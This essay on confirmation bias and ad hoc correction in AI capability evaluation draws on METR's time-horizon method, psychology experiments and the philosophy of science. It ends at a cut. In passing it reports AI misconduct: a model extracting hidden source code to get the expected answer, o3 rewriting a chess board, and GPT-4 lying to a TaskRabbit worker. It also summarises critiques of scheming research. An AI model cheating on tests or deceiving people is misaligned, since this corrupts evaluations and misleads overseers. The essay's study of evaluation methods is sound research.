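# Confirmation bias and ad hoc correction of anomalous results in AI capability evaluation

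## How an AI capability test works and where a surprising result can be corrected

An AI capability evaluation tests what an AI system can do. An evaluator gives the system a set of tasks, scores its attempts and draws a conclusion, for instance that a model can fix most small software bugs. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a rule for scoring them. Companies quote evaluation results when they release and market models, and lawmakers have begun to rely on them too. In *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, a review of about 110 critical studies, Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues point to several provisions of the EU AI Act that involve benchmarks.

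Evaluators begin a test with a view of what AI systems can do or how fast they improve, called here their favoured model of capability. It may be optimistic (each generation beats the last) or sceptical (the systems mostly repeat what they have memorised). An anomalous result is a measurement that would be improbable if the favoured model were correct. Confirmation bias means seeking, weighing or interpreting evidence in ways that favour a belief one already holds.

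A score is evidence about capability only if certain auxiliary assumptions hold, such as that the answer key is right, the software works, and the model had enough time. When a score conflicts with the evaluator's favoured belief, the evaluator can give up either the belief or one of these assumptions, and quite often an assumption really is wrong. An ad hoc correction is a change, made after seeing the result, that removes this conflict but has no independent support. Evaluators can make such changes because of researcher degrees of freedom, the defensible choices of design and analysis that remain open after they can see the data.

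### One evaluation from tasks to conclusion

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, is a useful example because its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* sets out its procedure step by step. METR estimates a model's 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, at which the model succeeds about half the time. Models usually finish tasks much faster than people do, so a two-hour horizon does not mean that the model works for two hours. A model's chance of success also varies between tasks of similar length. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks that take an expert between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third and gave mixed results on the rest. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025), which introduced the measure, reported that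 the horizon of the best models had doubled about every seven months since 2019, and a trend like that can easily become a hypothesis that researchers favour.

An evaluator first chooses the tasks. METR uses more than a hundred that a program can score automatically, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. In a note on the method's limits published by METR (2026), one of the original paper's main authors writes that benchmark developers mostly make tasks that models cannot do yet but may manage in a year or two, and he concedes that selection bias is possible. After scoring, the evaluator can still repair a task, drop it or exclude a whole field. Excluding fields changes the ranking on GDPx, a test of long professional tasks that the research firm SemiAnalysis announced in November 2026. According to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*,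 Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 12% and GPT-6 Astra third with 9.6%. SemiAnalysis held that safety filters had lowered both scores. Without the three fields where the filters acted, Astra comes first. Both rankings are defensible, because the full one shows what a customer gets and the reduced one is closer to what the models could do without the filters.

The next part of a test is the harness, the software around the model, which includes prompts, tools, memory and limits on time or tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show its best performance. METR does this on a small set of practice tasks, where its staff pick a harness and adjust it to remove "spurious failures". Keeping the practice tasks separate from the scored ones is a safeguard, but somebody still has to decide which failures are spurious, and an evaluator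 who expects a strong model will judge more of them to be spurious. The choice of harness can change a score substantially. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9% with one harness and 62.7% with another on ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle environments. METR also slightly modified its usual harness for the models o1 and o1-preview, according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.

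Then METR runs the model six times on each task, about a thousand runs in all. This should take a day, but in practice the infrastructure breaks or a task turns out to need fixing, and staff restart runs. Afterwards they check whether the model had enough tokens. At this stage, staff can still choose which runs to repeat and whether to raise the token limit.

Scoring is mostly mechanical, but models sometimes get the marks without doing the task. Programs and people flag such runs, and several reviewers decide how to re-score them. In METR's (2026) report on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the result depended heavily on how these runs were scored. Among other things, the model had extracted hidden source code that revealed an expected answer. If cheating attempts count as failures, which is METR's standard rule, the 50% time horizon is about 11.3 hours. If they count as successes, it is more than 270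 hours. If METR excludes them, the estimate is 71 hours, with a 95% confidence interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. METR did not consider any of the three a robust measurement.

Scores for open-ended work depend on human judgement from the start. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's November 2026 update by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), covers such work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations, which its researchers then scored, and that the staff found none of them useful. That verdict may well be right, but when graders know that a model wrote the work, their expectations can affect the grade directly because no answer key determines it.

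METR fits a curve to the scores that relates a model's chance of success to how long a task takes humans. The model's time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%. An analyst can change the shape of the curve or the method of averaging human times after seeing the result. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, found that accounting for failed human attempts raises the horizons by 28 to 47%, while the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation he tried. An evaluator therefore has considerable freedom to change one model's horizon, but much less to change the trend. The published uncertainty for a single model is also wide. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to over 20 hours.

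The last step is to interpret the score. *Position* (2025) points out that a higher score may represent average performance on these particular questions or mastery of some underlying skill. An evaluator who dislikes a result can switch from one interpretation to the other. METR concluded that GPT-5.6 Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, citing the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. This seems sensible, because prior knowledge is a better guide than estimates that range from 11 hours to more than 270. However, a conclusion that relies on the trend cannot later count as new evidence for it.

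A surprising result can also affect the decision to publish. METR's policy is to publish once a model is public and METR has an estimate it "can stand behind", and an estimate that looks odd is harder to stand behind. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a proposed reporting list, asks evaluators to disclose many of the choices above, including the rules for excluding tasks, the number of runs and which analyses they specified in advance.

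### A new model scores below its predecessor

Suppose an evaluator gives a benchmark of 200 questions to a new model, B, which gets 41% of them right. Its predecessor, A, got 63%. The evaluator believes that new models are better than old ones, and the company that built B says so too. Something has gone wrong, and there are many possible causes.

| What could be at fault | What the evaluator would then observe |
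|---|---|
| The answer key | Experts who have not seen either model's answers solve the questions afresh and disagree with the key, mostly where B lost marks |
| The token limit | B's failed attempts break off at the limit, and a higher limit helps B much more than A |
| The prompt or answer format | B's output contains the right answer in a form that the scoring program misses |
| Faulty access or a safety filter | B does better through another provider, or many of its failures turn out to be refusals |
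| Bad luck | B recovers on fresh runs and a fresh sample of questions, with nothing else changed |
| A contaminated earlier score | On newly written questions of the same kind, A falls towards B |
| The belief in progress | The gap survives all these checks, and B also trails A on other tests of the same skill |

Simple arithmetic already thins out the list. Take luck. If each question is an independent draw, the standard error of the difference between the two scores is about 4.9 percentage points, so a gap of 22 points is about four and a half standard errors wide. Luck will not do. With only 30 questions the standard error would be about 12.6 points, and the same gap would be less than twice that, which makes luck a live possibility. (Running the same questions again would not settle it, because this tests only whether B varies from run to run, and the sample of questions might itself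 have been unkind to B.)

The answer key could also be at fault. Reiter notes in *Do a sanity check on your experiments* that around 10% of MMLU, a widely used benchmark of exam-style questions, was wrong. The same error rate here would mean 20 bad questions, so correcting the key could raise B's score by at most 10 points. To close nearly the whole gap, A would also have to lose about 10 points, which could happen only if A had given the key's wrong answers. A model that matches a key's mistakes that closely has probably seen the key, so the complaint would then be about contamination, the leaking of test material into a model's training data.

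An honest evaluator could work through every row of the table. The trouble comes from the order in which they do so and when they stop. Suppose the evaluator raises the token limit and B's score rises to 58%, then rewords the prompt and it rises to 66%. That is three points above A, the old model, which looks right to the evaluator, who writes it up without reaching the last row of the table. Both changes were reasonable, but A was never tested with the higher limit or the new prompt, and with them it might have scored 75%.

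### A sceptic meets a high score

Now suppose that B scores 90% and the evaluator thinks language models have stopped improving. This evaluator finds the 90% anomalous and doubts a different set of auxiliary assumptions. The questions may have leaked into B's training data, B may have found a way to read the answers, a lenient grader may have passed half-finished work, or the harness may have done the hard part of the tasks. All of these problems do occur. The evaluator could detect a leak by testing B on new questions, detect a trick by reading the record of B's actions, and use a simpler harness to find out how much of the score came from the software around the model. The evaluator tries these checks one after another and stops when the score drops to 65%.

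Reiter advises researchers to look for outputs that are "too good to be true", and recalls a student whose simple model reached 100% accuracy on a difficult task, probably because of contamination. This advice is useful here, but on its own it catches only errors that raise a score, and errors also occur in unremarkable results. When Reiter's group tried to reproduce experiments from five papers, every one had bugs, reporting errors or similar faults. One fault came to light because two systems had identical scores, which is odd even when the scores are not impressive.

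GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3 with one harness and 99.9% with another. An optimist may say that the first harness kept the model from showing its full ability, and a sceptic may say that the second gave it too much help. Both are claims about an auxiliary assumption, and each needs evidence beyond the fact that it supports the score the evaluator prefers.

### Bias, fraud, marketing and repair

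Outsiders may not be able to tell from a changed score why it was changed. A researcher commits fraud by inventing runs or reporting a number they know to be false. Confirmation bias can change a score without the researcher knowingly deceiving anyone. The evaluator in the first example believed that 66% was the true figure and could have defended every step that led to it.

In commercial selective reporting, a company publishes its flattering results because it has a product to sell, even though its staff may understand all of the results correctly. Companies can spend a lot of money to get such results. Eriksson and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI spent hundreds of thousands of dollars on computing to obtain a high score on an earlier ARC-AGI benchmark. Commercial influence can also reach outside evaluators. OpenAI had to approve METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol before publication.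 METR states that it did not change its conclusions in response, but also that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that rested on non-public information.

Honest error correction changes a number because something was wrong with it. In March 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its statistical fitting and listed the correction on its public results page. A surprising score may well prompt such a correction, but that does not discredit it, because the error would have existed even if everyone had liked the score.

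*Questionable Practices in Machine Learning* (Leech et al., 2024) catalogues practices that can undermine a reported result but fall short of outright fraud. A later version lists 44 of them, grouped into contamination, cherry-picking and misreporting. Much of the contamination is not a response to any result. A developer who trains a model on text from the web may include test questions in the training data before anyone has run the test.

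Cherry-picking is a response to unwelcome results. A researcher can pick the best of several random seeds (the starting numbers that fix the chance elements of a run) only after seeing the others do worse. Researchers may also switch to a more favorable prompt or harness after a poor score, or report only the subset of a benchmark on which the model did well. Some misreporting belongs in this category too, especially leaving failed attempts out of the write-up. The researcher may be chasing a record or may sincerely think that the bad run was broken, but the catalogue does not need to settle which, because the reported number is distorted in the same way.

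Leech and co-authors were thinking mainly of one incentive, the wish to report a record score, so most of the practices they list raise the score of a developer's own model. They also list the sceptic's methods, but as things researchers do to a competitor's model, such as leaving it untuned or giving it less computing time than their own.

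## Evidence that expectations change how researchers treat data

Very little of the evidence that expectations change how researchers treat data comes from studies of people who evaluate AI. Psychologists have run experiments on students, journal reviewers and scientists in other fields, and historians have gone through physicists' notebooks. Researchers could test AI evaluators directly by giving them identical runs, telling half of the evaluators that the score was surprisingly low, and counting the faults each half found. None of the studies below did this, so applying their findings to AI evaluation requires assuming that AI evaluators behave like other people who work with data.

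### Choosing what to check

In *On the Failure to Eliminate Hypotheses in a Conceptual Task*, Peter Wason (1960) told 29 students that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule he had in mind. They could propose other triples and hear whether each one fitted, and they announced the rule once they were sure of it. Many students guessed something like "numbers that go up by two", tried 8, 10, 12, heard that it fitted and became more confident. The rule was any three numbers in increasing order, and only six students got it right at their first announcement. Wason concluded that people look for confirmation of their guesses and rarely try to refute them.

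Klayman and Ha (1987) interpreted the result more charitably in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*. They argued that people follow a positive test strategy, trying cases where they expect the answer to be yes. This is often a good way to find out that a guess is wrong. If the true rule had been "goes up by two" and a student had guessed "any increasing numbers", testing 1, 5, 9 would have produced a no. The strategy fails in Wason's task because his rule was broader than the typical guess, so every triple that fitted the guess also fitted the rule.

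An evaluator can make the same mistake even when she has no wish to protect a belief. Suppose she suspects that faulty runs cause low scores, so she inspects the low scores. She will find faulty runs there, and each one will seem to support her suspicion. But she won't learn whether high-scoring runs are faulty just as often, because she hasn't inspected them. This is one-sided checking, which means looking for errors only or mainly in results that contradict expectations. Klayman and Ha's analysis implies an easy remedy, which is to inspect some high scores too.

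### Judging a study by its result

Lord, Ross and Lepper (1979), in *Biased assimilation and attitude polarization*, studied how people judge evidence they are given. From 151 Stanford undergraduates, they picked 48 with firm views on the death penalty, half in favour and half against. Each student read about two invented studies, one finding that executions deter murder and the other finding that they do not. The researchers varied which method went with which finding, so a real difference in quality could not explain the ratings. On a scale from −8 to 8, supporters of the death penalty rated the quality of the pro-deterrence study at 1.5 and the other study at −1.6. Opponents rated them at −2.1 and −0.3, respectively.

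The students read the finding alone first, then the method and criticisms of it. Guess and Coppock (2020), who repeated the experiment, also report how the original students said their views had changed at each stage. After reading only that executions do not deter crime, supporters moved 0.7 points against the death penalty. After reading the method and criticisms, they reported a shift of 0.7 points in favour. The details seem to have given them reasons to dismiss the finding. This reversal may be a fluke, since in the repeat, with 118 people, neither side moved much towards the unwelcome finding even at first. The quality ratings in the repeat were similar to the original ones, with each side rating the study that supported its view about three points higher.

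Lord and colleagues also reported that the mixed evidence left both sides more extreme, but this claim is less well supported. Their study had no control group and relied on students' own reports of how much their views had changed. When Guess and Coppock randomly gave people different amounts of evidence for and against, both sides moved in the direction of the evidence. Kuhn and Lao, in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, found that genuine polarisation occurs but is infrequent, and Benoît and Dubra (2016), in *A Theory of Rational Attitude Polarization*, argue that it can arise even from an unbiased reading of evidence. So an evaluator may well mark down an unwelcome result and still be partly persuaded by it.

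Edwards and Smith (1996) found in *A Disconfirmation Bias in the Evaluation of Arguments* that people spend longer on arguments that conflict with their beliefs, think of more objections to them and then judge them weaker. Someone who searches longer will usually find more faults, and those faults may be real.

Peer reviewers show a similar pattern. For *Publication Prejudices*, Mahoney (1977) sent a short paper to 75 guest reviewers of a behaviourist journal. It described a fictitious experiment on whether rewarding children for an activity undermines their interest in it, which behaviourists mostly denied. All the reviewers got the same introduction and methods, but Mahoney swapped the labels and data of two curves so that one group saw results that supported behaviourism and another saw results that contradicted it. A third group saw no results. On a scale from 0 to 6, reviewers gave the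 methods an average of 4.2 when the results supported behaviourism, 2.4 when they contradicted it, and 3.4 when there were no results. Reviewers who saw supportive results usually advised accepting the paper after moderate revision, while the average reviewer who saw contradictory results urged major revision or rejection.

Mahoney's manuscript also contained an unplanned mistake. It gave the number of children as eight, although the procedure it described required a number divisible by three. The mistake was noticed by 25% of the reviewers who received welcome results and 71.4% of those who received unwelcome ones. Of the findings from these experiments, this one most closely resembles an evaluator finding a bug only in a score he dislikes.

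Mahoney's result deserves some caution. The percentages represent 3 of 12 reviewers and 10 of 14, a difference that only just reaches statistical significance. Mahoney gave two other groups ambiguous data, with a discussion interpreting the data as evidence either for or against behaviourism. In those groups, 53.8% of reviewers given the supportive discussion caught the mistake, compared with 28.6% of those given the critical one, which is the reverse of what bias would predict. He also inferred the reviewers' beliefs from their connection with the journal instead of asking them.

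EASE's *Positive-outcome bias in peer review* (2010) summarises a later, larger medical trial in which Emerson and colleagues gave 210 reviewers one of two versions of a paper. The versions differed only in whether the main finding was positive or showed no difference. Reviewers found more errors in the no-difference version and scored the methods of the positive one higher. According to Science News' *Journal bias*, both versions contained the same five deliberate mistakes. The trial varied whether a treatment appeared to work, not whether the reviewers believed in it, so it is evidence of a preference for positive findings and only indirectly of confirmation bias. That preference may also be weaker than the trial suggested. Discover's *Do peer reviewers prefer significant results* describes a more recent field experiment that found a real but not huge effect. The experiment was preregistered,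 meaning that the researchers recorded their hypotheses and planned analysis before the results were known.

The best evidence here that belief itself affects how researchers judge evidence is *The Influence of Prior Beliefs on Scientific Judgments of Evidence Quality* (Koehler, 1993). In the first study, advanced graduate students in the sciences judged research reports to be of higher quality when the reports agreed with what they already believed, and the effect was larger among students with stronger beliefs. The second study found the same tendency among working scientists on opposite sides of the dispute over extrasensory perception. According to *Koehler's influence on my prior beliefs* (2013), Koehler wrote to 195 parapsychologists, of whom 38% replied, and 131 sceptics, of whom 30% replied. People with strong opinions may have been more likely to reply, which could exaggerate the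 effect. But the survey found the effect in both groups, so an account of bias in AI evaluation has to allow for it among both optimists and sceptics.

### What researchers do with an anomaly

Researchers can respond to an unwelcome result in ways other than giving it a low rating. *The Role of Anomalous Data in Knowledge Acquisition* (Chinn and Brewer, 1993) lists seven responses, using examples from the history of science and from psychology. The table applies this list to the earlier example of model B, which scored 41% against its predecessor's 63%.

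| Response to the anomalous result | What the evaluator of model B might do |
|---|---|
| Ignore it | Write up the other benchmarks and never mention this one |
| Reject it | Declare the run broken and delete the score |
| Exclude it from what the theory covers | Accept the score but reply that the belief was about writing software, and this is a science quiz |
| Hold it in abeyance | Publish the score, offer no explanation and expect that one will turn up |
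| Reinterpret it | Accept the 41% but put it down to B's refusing questions it could have answered |
| Change the theory at its edges | Concede that B is worse at science questions because its developer concentrated on coding, and still hold that new models are better overall |
| Change the theory | Give up the belief that each new model beats the last |

The evaluator abandons the belief only in the last row. The other six responses may still be right, since B may really have refused half the questions, or the run may really have been broken. The list separates responses that people tend to lump together as "explaining away". For example, an evaluator who rejects a score needs evidence of a fault in the measurement, while one who reinterprets it accepts the measurement and needs a reason to think that it reflects something other than ability.

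Chinn and Brewer later added an eighth response, expressing uncertainty about whether the data are valid. METR responded this way when it refused to call any of its estimates for GPT-5.6 Sol robust.

In the 1990s, the psychologist Kevin Dunbar observed how scientists dealt with anomalies by sitting in on meetings at leading molecular biology laboratories, where researchers presented new results to colleagues. When he and his colleagues later counted the results discussed at such meetings, more than half had not matched the prediction. The scientists at first blamed most of these unexpected results on a fault in the method. They became much more willing to revise the theory when the unexpected result recurred after they had repeated or improved the experiment.

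This picture is more favourable than the one from the rating experiments. Blaming the method first is sensible in a laboratory where methods often fail, and the biologists tested that explanation by repeating the experiment. They also had colleagues in the room who did not share their hopes for the result. An evaluator who restarts a failed run and accepts whatever comes out is doing what the biologists did, but one who restarts it until the score looks right is blaming the method without accepting a repeat result that could prove him wrong.

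### Physicists and the values they expected

Robert Millikan measured the charge of the electron by timing charged oil drops as they fell through air and rose in an electric field. He believed that every drop carried a whole number of identical charges, while his rival Felix Ehrenhaft claimed to have found smaller charges. In his 1913 paper, Millikan reported 58 drops and stated that these were all the drops he had studied over 60 consecutive days. His notebooks contradict this. He wrote beside some drops that they were beautiful and he should publish them, and beside others that the error was too high to use.

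Allan Franklin (1981), in *Millikan's Published and Unpublished Data on Oil Drops*, examined Millikan's notebooks and defended most of his selection of data. Franklin counted 107 drops from the period when Millikan thought the apparatus was working properly, of which Millikan left out 49. Millikan never calculated a charge for many of these, so he could hardly have excluded them for giving an inconvenient value. Others had too few timings or needed uncertain corrections. A few exclusions do look like attempts to make the results agree better. When Franklin recalculated the electron's charge with the usable omitted drops included, the value barely changed, though its statistical error grew a little.

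This defends Millikan's number but not his statement that he had left nothing out. Readers who believed that statement would have thought the measurements more uniform than they were. His number was also about 0.6% too low, roughly three times his stated error, mainly because he had used a slightly wrong figure for the viscosity of air. That error was unrelated to his choice of drops and affected all the drops he had inspected one by one.

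Richard Feynman told an anecdote about later measurements of the electron's charge. He said physicists looked hard for a mistake when their value was well above Millikan's but not when it was close to his, so the accepted value rose slowly. Henrion and Fischhoff (1986), in *Assessing Uncertainty in Physical Constants*, studied the published record more systematically by comparing old measurements with later, better values. They found that physicists had been too confident, since the true value fell outside the stated range of error more often than it should have.

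Close agreement between measurements can mislead, as it did with the speed of light. Five measurements made between 1928 and 1941 ranged from about 299,768 to 299,778 kilometres per second, each with a stated error of typically around 10. If those were standard errors and the measurements were independent, the lowest and highest should have differed by about 23, but they differed by only 10. All five were below the modern value of 299,792. In 1941 the physicist Raymond Birge recommended 299,776 with an error of 4, which was too low by about four times that error.

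Physicists may have kept looking for faults until their results came close to the accepted figure and then stopped, which would produce such a cluster. But several of the experiments also used the same kind of electrical shutter to chop the light, and a fault common to these shutters could have lowered the results together. A range this narrow is also not extremely improbable with only five measurements. Nobody can tell from the published values alone which explanation is right, which is one reason some physicists now hide the result from themselves until they have finalized their analysis.

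An analyst could look for the same sign in AI evaluation by checking whether new models' time horizons fall closer to the trend line than their wide confidence intervals would suggest. A close fit would be weak evidence by itself, because METR gives successive models many of the same tasks, and any peculiarity of those tasks would keep the estimates close to the trend even if researchers' expectations had no effect.

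### From talking apes to scheming models

*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) comes closest to directly discussing bias among AI researchers. In it, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute compare studies of AI "scheming" (covertly and strategically pursuing goals that people did not intend) with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language.

The ape language projects seemed at first to go very well. Allen and Beatrix Gardner raised a chimpanzee called Washoe almost as their child and taught her 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", which admirers took as a new phrase she had invented. Herbert Terrace hoped for similar success with his chimpanzee, Nim, but he recorded the sessions and counted the signs. The recordings showed trainers unconsciously prompting Nim for the right answers. Much of Nim's signing was repetition that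 tended to bring food or tickles, and one string of 16 signs amounted to asking for an orange over and over. Terrace's evidence is more persuasive because he had wanted the opposite result. Funders withdrew from the field after he published.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the scheming research relies on anecdotes, often lacks hypotheses and control conditions, has no clear theory of what would count as scheming, and exaggerates its findings. In a famous anecdote, GPT-4 hires a worker on the TaskRabbit website to solve a CAPTCHA, a test meant to keep out bots, and lies to him about being blind, but a researcher had suggested TaskRabbit and did the browsing. A study of models that cheat at chess included unexpected moves in its definition of a hack, though these might just have been bad moves. Summerfield and colleagues accept that study's main finding for the model o3, which tried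 to rewrite the board in 74% of games.

They also suspect motivated reasoning, because a small and tight-knit community that expects very powerful AI soon has written most of the papers. That is a reason to look for bias, but they report no test in which worried and unworried readers scored the same transcripts. A missing control condition is a defect whatever the researcher believes. They also concede that the ape comparison fails in one respect, because AI capabilities are growing fast and a slow, careful study may arrive too late to be useful.

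A co-author of several of the criticised papers welcomed much of this but replied that the need for controls depends on what a researcher wants to know. Controls are essential for finding out how inclined a model is to misbehave, because researchers can get a model to do almost anything by instructing it to. A single demonstration may be enough to show that a model is capable of something, provided that the behaviour is too sophisticated to be an accident. Controls also matter less in red-teaming, where researchers hunt for failures, because one counterexample refutes the claim that a model always follows its rules. The co-author rejected the complaint about words such as "pretending", arguing that a model plays characters and that characters have beliefs and aims.

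This reply seems right for tests of capability, although, as the co-author also recognises, people easily overrate how sophisticated a behaviour is. Terrace's trainers had watched Nim produce suitable signs many times, but they needed a way to find out whether he would have produced them without the prompts. Likewise, when a model solves a hard problem, observers have to rule out hints in the prompt and a leaked answer before that one success counts for much.

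Leavens, Bard and Hopkins (2017), in *The mismeasure of ape social cognition*, make the opposite charge, that researchers convinced of human superiority have been explaining away what apes can do. They examined nine well-known studies that compared apes with children and credited the children with better social understanding. In all nine, only the apes were in cages. The children had also grown up among people who pointed at things, while most of the apes had not. One study compared one-year-old infants with apes that averaged 19 years old.

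Sometimes the difference shrank when researchers changed the procedure. In one of the nine studies, about half the children pointed at an out-of-reach toy from where they were, while every ape first went as close to the food as it could. However, the toys were less than 2 metres away and the food was 6 metres away. When Leavens and other colleagues put food at roughly the children's distance from 166 chimpanzees, about half of the chimpanzees signalled from where they were. Another reanalysis, which found that apes followed a pointing finger as well as children did, is less convincing because it rested on only two apes, both raised among people and chosen after the results were in. Leavens and colleagues also have a favoured view, so others should check their exceptions as strictly as anyone else's. In a University of Portsmouth press release, Leavens allowed that research may yet find a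 real difference between the species.

In a study by Povinelli and colleagues, chimpanzees outperformed three-year-olds at telling where a person was looking, yet the researchers concluded that the chimpanzees understood attention less well. They argued that an animal with a real grasp of attention should not respond to the difference in gaze in that particular condition, so a chimpanzee that did respond must be following a simpler cue. Without that argument, their conclusion would sound like an excuse, and an AI sceptic who treats every high score as a sign of memorisation can sound much the same. If the argument was right, human adults should not respond to the difference either. When Thomas and colleagues gave adults the task, the adults responded just as the chimpanzees had.

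## When a correction is justified and when it is ad hoc

A physicist can never test a hypothesis in isolation. The French physicist Pierre Duhem illustrated this in *Physical Theory and Experiment* with a case from optics. Newton thought that light consisted of tiny projectiles, and his theory implied that light travels faster in water than in air. Léon Foucault compared the two speeds and found that light was slower in water. François Arago, who had proposed the comparison, thought that such a result would refute the projectile theory. But Newton's prediction also depended on assumptions about how water attracts and repels the projectiles, so Foucault's measurement showed only that at least one claim in the whole group was false, not which one.

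AI evaluators are in the same position. If they expect a high score assuming that the trend in AI capability holds and the harness works, a low score shows only that at least one of those assumptions is wrong.

Duhem compared the physicist to a doctor, who must diagnose from the symptoms of a whole body, rather than to a watchmaker, who can take a stopped watch apart and look at each wheel. An AI evaluator is often closer to the watchmaker. She can ask experts to solve the questions again without involving the model, or raise the token limit and change nothing else. *Corroboration and auxiliary hypotheses* (2010) argues, against Duhem's more pessimistic readers, that scientists can test auxiliary assumptions too, and that some earn more support than others. But an outside evaluator usually cannot inspect a company's training data, so she has to infer contamination from symptoms.

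*Pierre Duhem on the Testing of Hypotheses* (Joy, 1979) argues that Duhem did not show that people can save any belief by adjusting something else, though some philosophers have read him that way. Duhem thought that "good sense" settles whether to keep correcting a theory or give it up when logic cannot. Jean-Baptiste Biot defended the projectile theory of light for years with one correction after another, then gave it up after Foucault's experiment, although he could have kept correcting it without contradiction. Good sense is a vague standard, and Duhem admitted that vanity makes physicists too indulgent towards their own systems and too severe towards other people's. He described a stricter rule for physiology, under which a physiologist who sees an unexpected movement may not attribute it to a secondary cause unless a special experiment has given evidence of that cause. This would be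 a good rule for evaluators as well.

### Neptune and Vulcan

By the 1840s, Uranus had drifted off its calculated course. Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's law of gravitation but dropped the assumption that there were no further planets, and calculated where an unseen planet would have to be. In 1846, astronomers in Berlin found Neptune within about one degree of that position.

Le Verrier later tried the same thing with Mercury. The point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts about 43 arcseconds (43/3600 of a degree) more per century than Newton's theory predicts. In 1859 he proposed that unseen matter inside Mercury's orbit caused the extra shift. A country doctor reported a dark spot crossing the Sun, people began calling the supposed planet Vulcan, and astronomers looked for it for decades, particularly during eclipses. Several claimed to have seen it, but nobody could confirm a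 sighting. In 1915 Einstein showed that general relativity accounts for the extra shift without any planet.

Le Verrier defended Newton's law of gravity both times by proposing an unseen planet, so neither his motive nor the form of his argument can distinguish the good correction from the bad one. Neither proposal was ad hoc when he made it, because each time he gave astronomers a place to look. It would have been ad hoc to respond to every failed search for Vulcan by claiming that the planet was smaller or deeper in the Sun's glare, without offering a new way to detect it. Gershman (2019) cites Neptune as a case where resistance to contrary evidence led to a discovery, though psychologists commonly treat such resistance as a flaw in human reasoning.

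### Three standards

In *Falsifiability*, Karl Popper proposed that scientists should accept a new auxiliary hypothesis only if it makes their theory more testable, meaning that the theory rules out more than it did before. The Neptune hypothesis passes because Newton's theory with the extra planet ruled out an empty sky at the calculated position. Popper's example of a hypothesis that fails is Fitzgerald and Lorentz's suggestion that moving objects contract by just enough to explain why Michelson and Morley's experiment had not given the expected result. Popper thought this only restored the agreement between theory and experiment.

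"Something must have gone wrong with the harness" fails Popper's test because it is compatible with any score and any log. "The token limit cut off B's answers" passes because it would be false if B's failed attempts ended well short of the limit. Popper also allowed scientists to change their definitions if they then tested the altered theory as if it were new. An evaluator who responds to a low coding score by deciding that "capability" had always meant the ability to complete long projects has made a new claim and needs new evidence for it. Popper made an exception for a single odd measurement that nobody can repeat, which a scientist may harmlessly attribute to error. AI evaluators can seldom use this exception because they can usually run the model again.

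The Vulcan hypothesis also passes Popper's test, which shows the test's limits. A testable hypothesis can be false, and an evaluator can explain away an anomalous result with a testable hypothesis that she never tests.

Imre Lakatos, a philosopher at the London School of Economics, judged a series of changes rather than a single one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imre Lakatos* (2016) explains that he thought scientists work within research programmes. Each programme has a hard core of claims that its members refuse to give up and a protective belt of auxiliary assumptions that they adjust when a prediction fails. Lakatos did not object to these adjustments. A programme is progressive if its successive versions predict new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the new versions predict nothing new or their predictions keep failing. In his radio talk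 *Science and Pseudoscience*, Lakatos (1973) gave the return of Halley's comet as a success of the Newtonian programme and complained that Marxists had explained every failed prediction after the event.

Suppose an evaluator believes that time horizons double every seven months, and three new models in a row score below the trend. He blames the token limit for the first low score, refusals for the second and badly chosen tasks for the third. Each explanation may be true, but if he never uses any of them to make a prediction, such as how much the next model will gain from a higher token limit, his programme is degenerating. The same is true of a sceptic who attributes three high scores to contamination, a generous harness and a lenient grader, and predicts nothing from those explanations.

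Lakatos's standard is deliberately slow, too slow for an evaluator who has to publish a score next week. Critics of Copernicus argued that if the Earth circled the Sun, the nearer stars should appear to shift over the year, and nobody could see them do so. The shift was too small for anyone to detect until 1838, nearly three centuries after Copernicus published. Lakatos therefore thought that scientists could honestly stick with a degenerating programme as long as they kept its record public. In *Error and the Growth of Experimental Knowledge*, the philosopher Deborah Mayo (1996) notes a more serious weakness, which Lakatos had conceded: people can defend any hard core "progressively" by blaming suitable auxiliary hypotheses.

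Mayo's own standard is severity. In *Are Controversies in Statistics Relevant for Responsible AI/ML?*, she says that a claim lacks warrant if people have done little or nothing that would have detected its flaws. This standard applies to a correction as soon as somebody proposes it. Suppose an evaluator tries up to five changes to the harness, stopping when the score reaches the trend line, and each change has an independent 20% chance of lifting the score that far even if the trend has ended. The chance that at least one of the five will do so is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. She would therefore probably find a "fault" even if the harness had none, so finding one is very weak evidence that the harness was faulty.

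Mayo accepts some searches through the data. Police can search a whole database for a match to a criminal's DNA without discrediting the match, because they already know the DNA came from somebody and have a reliable method of tracing it. Likewise, if a server log shows that 40 runs crashed, an evaluator is justified in looking for the cause, because the log is evidence of a fault whether or not she likes the score.

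Mayo's audience disagreed about whether AI benchmarks are severe tests. The philosopher Ben Jantzen argued that competitors can climb a public leaderboard by submitting repeatedly, without getting better on unseen data. Mayo replied that competitions hold back hidden test data to prevent this. Ben Recht, a computer scientist at Berkeley, reports that he does not see the problem in practice. His own formal analysis implies that it should occur, and he says he has no idea why it doesn't.

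### Why a prediction can count for more

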